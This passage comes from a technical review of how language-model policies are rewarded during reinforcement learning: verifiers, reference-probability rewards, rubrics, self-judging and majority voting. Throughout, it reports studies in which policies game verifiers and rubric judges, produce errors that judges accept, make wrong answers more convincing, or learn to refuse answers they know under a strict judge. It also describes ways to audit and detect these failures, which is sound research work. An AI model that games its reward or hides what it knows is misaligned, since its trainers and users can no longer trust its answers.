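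The penalty also doesn't distinguish right answers from errors that the verifier accepts. In theory, training multiplies the probabilities of both by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. That keeps errors rare on questions the policy can already solve, but not on questions where an error is its only way to get a reward. In practice, training departs from this theory, as the multiplication experiment showed. Moya and colleagues prove more generally that no method using only the policy and the verifier can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing right answers.

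A stronger penalty also holds back real improvement, and at any strength a frozen copy of the starting model must process every answer.

### Catching errors while the policy trains

It is impossible to tell from the training record alone whether accepted answers are right. Moya and colleagues compare two cases with the same verifier, one in which every accepted answer is right and one in which some are wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so the policy receives the same updates and the records are identical. Any alarm based only on those records would go off equally often in both cases.

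Detecting errors therefore requires outside knowledge, which can be as simple as knowing that a solution needs several lines of working. When deceptive answers came to dominate in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, the answers became so short that training runs took 2.7 hours instead of at least 5.5. A sudden drop in length is a warning that takes no extra work to obtain, but it won't reveal errors that look like normal answers.

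A stronger judge can catch more of the policy's exploits. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, recommends scoring answers a second time with a panel of verifiers that the policy never trained against. Huang's team used only GPT-4o for this second scoring. At the price Chen and colleagues paid for verdicts without reasoning, grading 1,000 answers would cost about $2. If 1% of the policy's answers contained a new error, that sample would include about ten of them. Ten answers would hardly change the average grade, so it is better to read the answers on which the verifier and the stronger judge disagree.

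This check misses errors that both judges make. GPT-4o probably shares more than half of the teacher's errors on ExamQA, so people should also read some of the answers that both judges accept. Using the stronger judge for training doesn't solve the problem either. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studied rewards based on written criteria, found that a stronger judge reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it, and cost much more.

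If an audit finds new errors, retraining the verifier on the policy's latest answers seems a natural response, but the evidence for it is indirect. Aggarwal and colleagues got better policies from a judge trained on the kind of answers the policy gives, but that experiment didn't test repeated retraining during a run.

The source of the new labels would be critical for RM-7B. It probably rejects empty answers partly because its training data contained few of them labelled YES. If a policy began to produce many empty answers and the teacher labelled them, retraining on those labels could make RM-7B accept them. The labels would therefore have to come from people or from a judge that had passed a test on such answers. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model takes little compute, so most of the effort would go into getting reliable labels.

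Moya and colleagues propose using audit results to correct the policy directly. Auditors check some of the accepted answers, and the algorithm estimates $h$, the direction in parameter space that makes the errors they find more likely. Moving against $h$ would reduce those errors but might reduce right answers too. The method therefore removes the part of $h$ that lies along $g$, the direction that increases acceptance:

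$$u=-\lambda\left(h-\frac{g^\top h}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\right).$$

Training adds the correction $u$, with its strength $\lambda$ set in advance, to the normal update. For a small step, $u$ leaves the total chance of acceptance unchanged. So if the verifier accepts every right answer, any probability that $u$ takes from the wrong answers it accepts goes to right answers.

The team tested this by training a half-billion-parameter model to replace digits in a sequence. The verifier checked only part of each answer, and the prompt contained a shortcut that would pass this check. After ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of test answers, but only 2.2% were right. With the correction, 97.2% were right when auditors checked every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they checked a quarter of them.

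This was an easy case, because the model had learned one obvious shortcut before training and the auditors never made mistakes. Errors on ExamQA would be more varied, and RM-7B also rejects some right answers, which the guarantee doesn't allow for. The audits would also take a lot of work. If RM-7B accepted 30% of the 120,000 answers in one pass, checking a quarter of those would take 9,000 verdicts, compared with the 500 answers that people marked in the main agreement test.

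## Can the reference answer be dropped as well?

The reference answer can be dropped in some settings, but dropping the verifier is safer. A policy can learn from reference answers without a verifier. Rewards that use neither can raise accuracy for a while, but accuracy has often collapsed in long runs.

### Keeping the reference and dropping the verifier

RM-7B's soft reward is the probability it gives to YES after reading the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, take a probability from the policy itself. In their method, VeriFree, the policy writes its reasoning $z$ and stops before the final answer. The reference answer $a$ goes in that place, and the reward is the probability that the policy would have written exactly those words:

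$$R=\pi_\theta(a\mid x,z)$$

The reference answer to the wheat question is "Production of ATP and [H]". After sound reasoning, a policy might give this wording a probability of 0.05 and "production of ATP and NADH" a probability of 0.70. A good verifier would accept either, so the reasoning would receive an average reward of 0.75, compared with 0.05 under VeriFree. Reasoning that ends in photosynthesis might receive 0.001 under VeriFree, so the better reasoning still gets the higher reward, but by a much smaller margin than with a good verifier.

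The formula comes from exact matching. If only an answer identical to the reference earns 1, the average reward after the reasoning $z$ is

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)\,\mathbf{1}[y=a]=\pi_\theta(a\mid x,z).$$

VeriFree calculates this average instead of sampling one answer, which removes noise as a soft reward does. Gupta and Joshi point out that it also replaces the false positives of a model verifier with the false negatives of exact matching.

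This reward, unlike a separate verifier's, depends on the policy's own parameters $\theta$, so the gradient has a second term:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_z\Big[R\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x,z)\big)\Big]$$

The first term makes helpful reasoning more likely. The second trains the policy to write the reference answer after that reasoning, so it would gradually learn to write "[H]". The weight $R$ shrinks the second term when the policy gives the reference answer a low probability. If the reasoning leads to 7 apples but the reference is 6, the policy gives "6" a low probability, so the update hardly trains it to write 6. Two earlier methods gave the second term a fixed weight of 1, which teaches the policy to contradict its own reasoning in such cases.

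Zhou and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions, once with VeriFree and once with Ma's General-Verifier:

| Policy | Test | Untrained | General-Verifier | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | MMLU-Pro | 33.3% | 47.0% | 46.9% |
| 4 billion | MMLU-Pro | 47.2% | 63.0% | 63.5% |
| 8 billion | MMLU-Pro | 59.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 1.7 billion | SuperGPQA | 17.4% | 24.5% | 24.8% |
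| 4 billion | SuperGPQA | 24.7% | 34.3% | 35.1% |
| 8 billion | SuperGPQA | 31.0% | 37.1% | 38.0% |

VeriFree did about as well as the trained verifier or slightly better, without keeping a second model in memory. The runs with the verifier also included a penalty for answers whose length differed from the reference, so the comparison doesn't isolate the verifier's effect. The team also kept only questions with reference answers shorter than seven tokens, where there are few ways to word a correct answer.

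That limit has a reason. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so one unlikely word can wipe out the reward. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, use the mean instead. If $p_t$ is the probability of the reference's token $t$, and $r'$ is the same mean when the policy skips the reasoning, the reward is

$$\hat r=\text{clip}\big(r-r',\,0,\,1\big),\qquad r=\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{t} p_t.$$

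If the three tokens of a reference have probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 multiplies their product, the likelihood of the whole sequence, by five but moves their mean only from 0.54 to 0.55. Replacing the mean with this likelihood lowered the score on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, from 55.4% to 33.5%, below the untrained model's 41.4%. Subtracting $r'$ means that the policy gets no reward for words it could have predicted from the question alone.

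Qwen2.5-7B, trained with RLPR on 77,000 questions outside mathematics, averaged 53.6% over seven benchmarks, compared with 52.6% for rule-based rewards, 52.0% for Ma's model trained with the General-Verifier and 49.4% for VeriFree. The General-Verifier model thus scored below rule-based rewards, although the verifier did better than rules in Ma's own matched comparison. Differences in data and training settings probably explain some of these gaps. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the policy, RLPR's lead over rules was larger, 42.3% to 38.5%.

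The team also checked the rewards against human verdicts on answers to 50 general questions. They measured the AUC, which is how often a reward ranks a right answer above a wrong one. It was 0.61 for rules, 0.69 for the General-Verifier and about 0.90 for the policy-style probability. For a yes-or-no verifier the AUC is roughly $(1+J)/2$, so 0.69 corresponds to a $J$ of 0.38. RM-7B's $J$ of 0.88 on ordinary answers would correspond to an AUC of 0.94. RM-7B was tested on different answers, so these figures don't show whether it is better than the policy-style probability, but the General-Verifier is clearly easier to beat than RM-7B.

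Averaging over tokens also has a weakness, because it can obscure a low probability on the decisive word. The reference for the Laozi question is "denies the decisive role of practice in understanding". A policy whose reasoning led to the opposite view might give "denies" a probability of 0.01, but the other seven words are easy to predict once "denies" is in place. If each gets 0.8, the mean is 0.70, compared with 0.81 for a policy that gives "denies" 0.9. The decisive word counts for less as the reference gets longer. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) notes that the experiments with both methods used references of about ten words, so they provide little evidence about paragraph-length answers.

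Neither method needs a teacher's verdicts, but both need all the reference answers that RM-7B needs. One advantage over a language-model judge is that answers without content should get almost no reward, because empty reasoning doesn't make the reference answer any more likely.

### Replacing the reference with a rubric

For long answers, the difficulty is deciding which parts of the reference matter. A *rubric* settles this in advance. Like Dash's checklists, it is a list of criteria that a judge marks as met ($c_j=1$) or not ($c_j=0$), but each criterion also has a weight $w_j$, and the reward is the weighted share:

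$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. For the display-driver question, a rubric might treat naming the common pins as essential, giving their numbers (1 and 40) as important, and explaining the connection's purpose as optional. A response that leaves out only the numbers would earn $1.3/2.0=0.65$.

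OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote most of the rubrics in this study, turning each reference answer into 7 to 20 criteria. In the variant that worked best, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the response one rating from 1 to 10 instead of applying the formula.

To find out how much the reference contributes, Gunjal's team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 medical prompts from HealthBench and tested it on 1,000 others. Physicians had written rubrics for all 4,500 prompts.

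| Source of reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, with neither reference nor rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against the reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric a model wrote without the reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric a model wrote from the reference | 35.9% |

The model-written rubrics scored 3.9 points lower without references, but still did as well as direct comparison with a reference. A model's general medical knowledge therefore seems to supply much of what a rubric needs. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, both judged the training responses and graded the test, so some of the gains may come from learning its preferences, as on ExamQA.

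People still have to provide references or rubrics in the better versions, but a document can replace both. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the judge checks the criteria against a source passage, while the policy gets only the question.

### How policies exploit rubrics

GPT-4o-mini is also the weak judge in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the May 2026 study that found exploitation with both weak and strong judges. On individual criteria, it agreed with a panel of three frontier models 83% of the time in medicine and 76% in science. The strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, agreed with the panel 92% of the time in both fields. Each judge supplied the rewards for training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

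Every 25 steps, the team looked at the criteria for which the training judge had newly begun to give credit, and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

These shares are probably too low, since a criterion counts only if the whole panel rejects it. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

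The weak judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the other judge, but both made the same kinds of mistake. The most common, at 33%, was to credit a criterion with two parts when the response met only one. For example, a judge might credit "names the common pins and gives their numbers" when the response only names the pins. Splitting such criteria would be an easy precaution. In most of the other mistakes, the judge gave credit for something the response only implied, or for being on the right topic.

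A better judge doesn't fix a bad rubric. Gupta and Joshi report that even when a strong judge had supplied the training rewards, strong judges comparing whole responses without the rubric preferred the model from before training on 78.4% of prompts. Training had made the responses more complete but less accurate and less concise. Every criterion in these rubrics had a positive weight, and most gave credit for including something, so a longer response could earn more credit while a false statement often went unpenalized. That explanation rests on correlations, but it suggests including criteria that penalize errors.

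### Judges without references

Without a reference or a rubric, a judge has only the question and the policy's answer, and its errors depend heavily on which model wrote that answer. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge one another's solutions. As cited earlier, RM-7B's teacher rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B and 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. In wrong solutions, weak models tend to contradict themselves, while strong models make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

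$J$ can't exceed the share of wrong answers a judge rejects, so it was at most 0.68 for the weaker model and 0.17 for the stronger one. A policy that improved that much during training could lose three quarters of its signal, though this is an extrapolation because the study compared different models, not one policy at different stages. On hard reasoning questions in ordinary language, the judges did worse than chance, so $J$ was negative.

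The policy can also learn to make its mistakes more convincing. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B judge its own answers to GSM8K problems and then trained it to prefer the ones it had accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its true accuracy stayed at about 20%. Even when judges from three model families all had to agree, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

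Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose by making the policy answer without reasoning. This matters because the gap between the acceptance rate and the true accuracy $t$ is

$$(1-t)\,\rho^+-t\,\rho^-\;\le\;1-t,$$

so a policy that is nearly always right leaves little room for inflation. With reasoning allowed and accuracy at 84%, the gap was only 9 points.

The judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's, compared with 71.9% when a prompt only told it to work out the problem and compare. The committed answer is in effect a reference that the judge writes itself. This worked because the judge could solve about 93% of these problems, and it would help much less on problems the judge gets wrong. References from a stronger model can help in the same way. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), references written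 by GPT-4o raised the accuracy of 11 judges by an average of 6.8 points.

Self-grading looks better in *Grad2Reward* (2026), where a 1.5-billion-parameter policy judged itself on open-ended medical and research tasks and came close to policies trained with larger judges. But Dash's team found that a policy grading its own checklists became too lenient and got worse. Self-grading may work better when the criteria are fixed and training is short, but the two setups differ too much to establish that.

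A strict judge can instead teach a policy to withhold answers it knows. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know" for a reward of 0.5. A lenient judge never taught the policy to abstain, so they raised the judge's threshold until it accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers. At that setting, the judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. Llama-3.1-8B then refused to name 98% of such capitals on new questions, although it had known them all. When the team blocked the words "I don't know", the model got 94% of the refused capitals right.

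The policy's accuracy and overall refusal rate didn't reveal the problem. A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent it, because the judges were uncertain in the same cases. A judge with access to the reference answers caused no such refusals.

### Majority votes among the policy's own answers

The policy can also produce its own labels by voting. It answers a question $k$ times, the most frequent final answer $\hat a$ becomes the label, and each answer $y_i$ earns

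$$r_i=\mathbf{1}[y_i=\hat a].$$

Majority voting needs no person or second model. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the AIME 2024 competition problems from 12.9% to 40.2%. At the start, only 37% of the majority labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose five of sixteen answers agree on a wrong number, one is right, and ten are wrong in different ways. The vote wrongly rewards the five and wrongly rejects the right answer, but it correctly rejects the other ten.

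That example still favours a wrong answer on its own question, so it's puzzling that such training helps. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains the benefit by looking at the whole batch. A question's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the policy's output on that question, since all questions share the same parameters. Wrong labels do harm only if they push the parameters in a common direction. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $B$ questions have wrong labels that push in unrelated directions, their combined push grows like $\sqrt{\varepsilon B}$, while the correct signal grows like $B$.

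In tests on five models, the update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the update from true answers, after correction for sampling noise. In one batch, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, but the update from votes still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them. Flipping 30% of correct labels at random left the direction unchanged, but flipping the same share by a shared rule destroyed it. Training on true answers still gave better final results than training on majority votes.

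When a model repeatedly makes the same error, that error can come to dominate its answers. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B-Base ended up answering "1" to almost every problem. Its training reward rose throughout, while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, the share of problems whose answer is 1. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small model whose majority answer on AIME 2025 was almost never correct. Its answers grew more consistent as its accuracy fell to zero.

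Taking more votes helps only if the right answer is already the most likely one. If it leads the next most likely answer by a margin $\Delta>0$, and there are $K$ possible answers, *Label-free steering* (2026) gives the bound

$$\Pr[\hat a\text{ is wrong}]\le (K-1)\,e^{-k\Delta^2/2}.$$

With five possible answers and a margin of 0.2, 256 votes lower the bound to about 2.4%. If a wrong answer is the most probable, more votes make it more likely to win.

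Long training is risky even when the votes start out mostly right. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports early gains followed by collapse, and recommends small datasets or training on the test questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, every reward of this kind in that study had collapsed by about 1,000 steps. Some early gains may not come from the votes. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, possibly because the model had already seen the benchmark.

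Fixing the votes before training seems safer, since the policy can't then change its own labels. In their trivia experiments, Yue and Vance did this by sampling 32 answers per question and using the majority answer as the label if at least 20 agreed. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. None of the 18 runs collapsed, and on average the policies scored within 0.2 points of those trained with an answer key.

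However, grading against the answer key used string matching, which rejected more than a third of correct answers on one of the three datasets. A judge that could read the reference answer did 3.1 points better than the vote. The runs also lasted only 120 steps and used a strong KL penalty. Choosing the cutoff requires some labelled questions, because the policy was so overconfident on one dataset that the cutoff had to be 27 instead of 20.

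A little outside checking can keep training on majority votes from failing. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that accepts a majority answer only if a program can verify a formal proof of it. This method averaged 35.4% over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.6% for training with true answers. In another study, labelling a well-chosen 20% of problems prevented collapse, but labelling a random 20% did not.

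### Which option suits which questions

For short factual answers, it makes sense to keep the reference and choose between a probability reward and a verifier. A probability reward is useful if the available verifier doesn't suit the policy, as when RM-7B failed with DeepSeek-Math-7B in mathematics. A verifier is better if the wording of right answers varies a lot, because it can accept a paraphrase that would earn little reward based on the policy's probability of the reference.

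Rubrics suit long answers with several requirements, and preferably a model should derive them from reference answers or source documents. The judge has to be strong, and some criteria should penalize false statements. A small sample of responses also needs grading as a whole, without the rubric, to catch what the rubric leaves out.

For questions nobody has answered, majority voting is reasonable in short runs if the policy already gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. It also needs a way to tell when two answers are the same. This is easy for numbers, but ExamQA answers can be paraphrased, so comparing them would again require a verifier. Another option is a judge that answers each question itself before grading, if it can solve most of the questions. If the policy and the judge are both usually wrong, someone has to supply labels or a program that can check the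 result.
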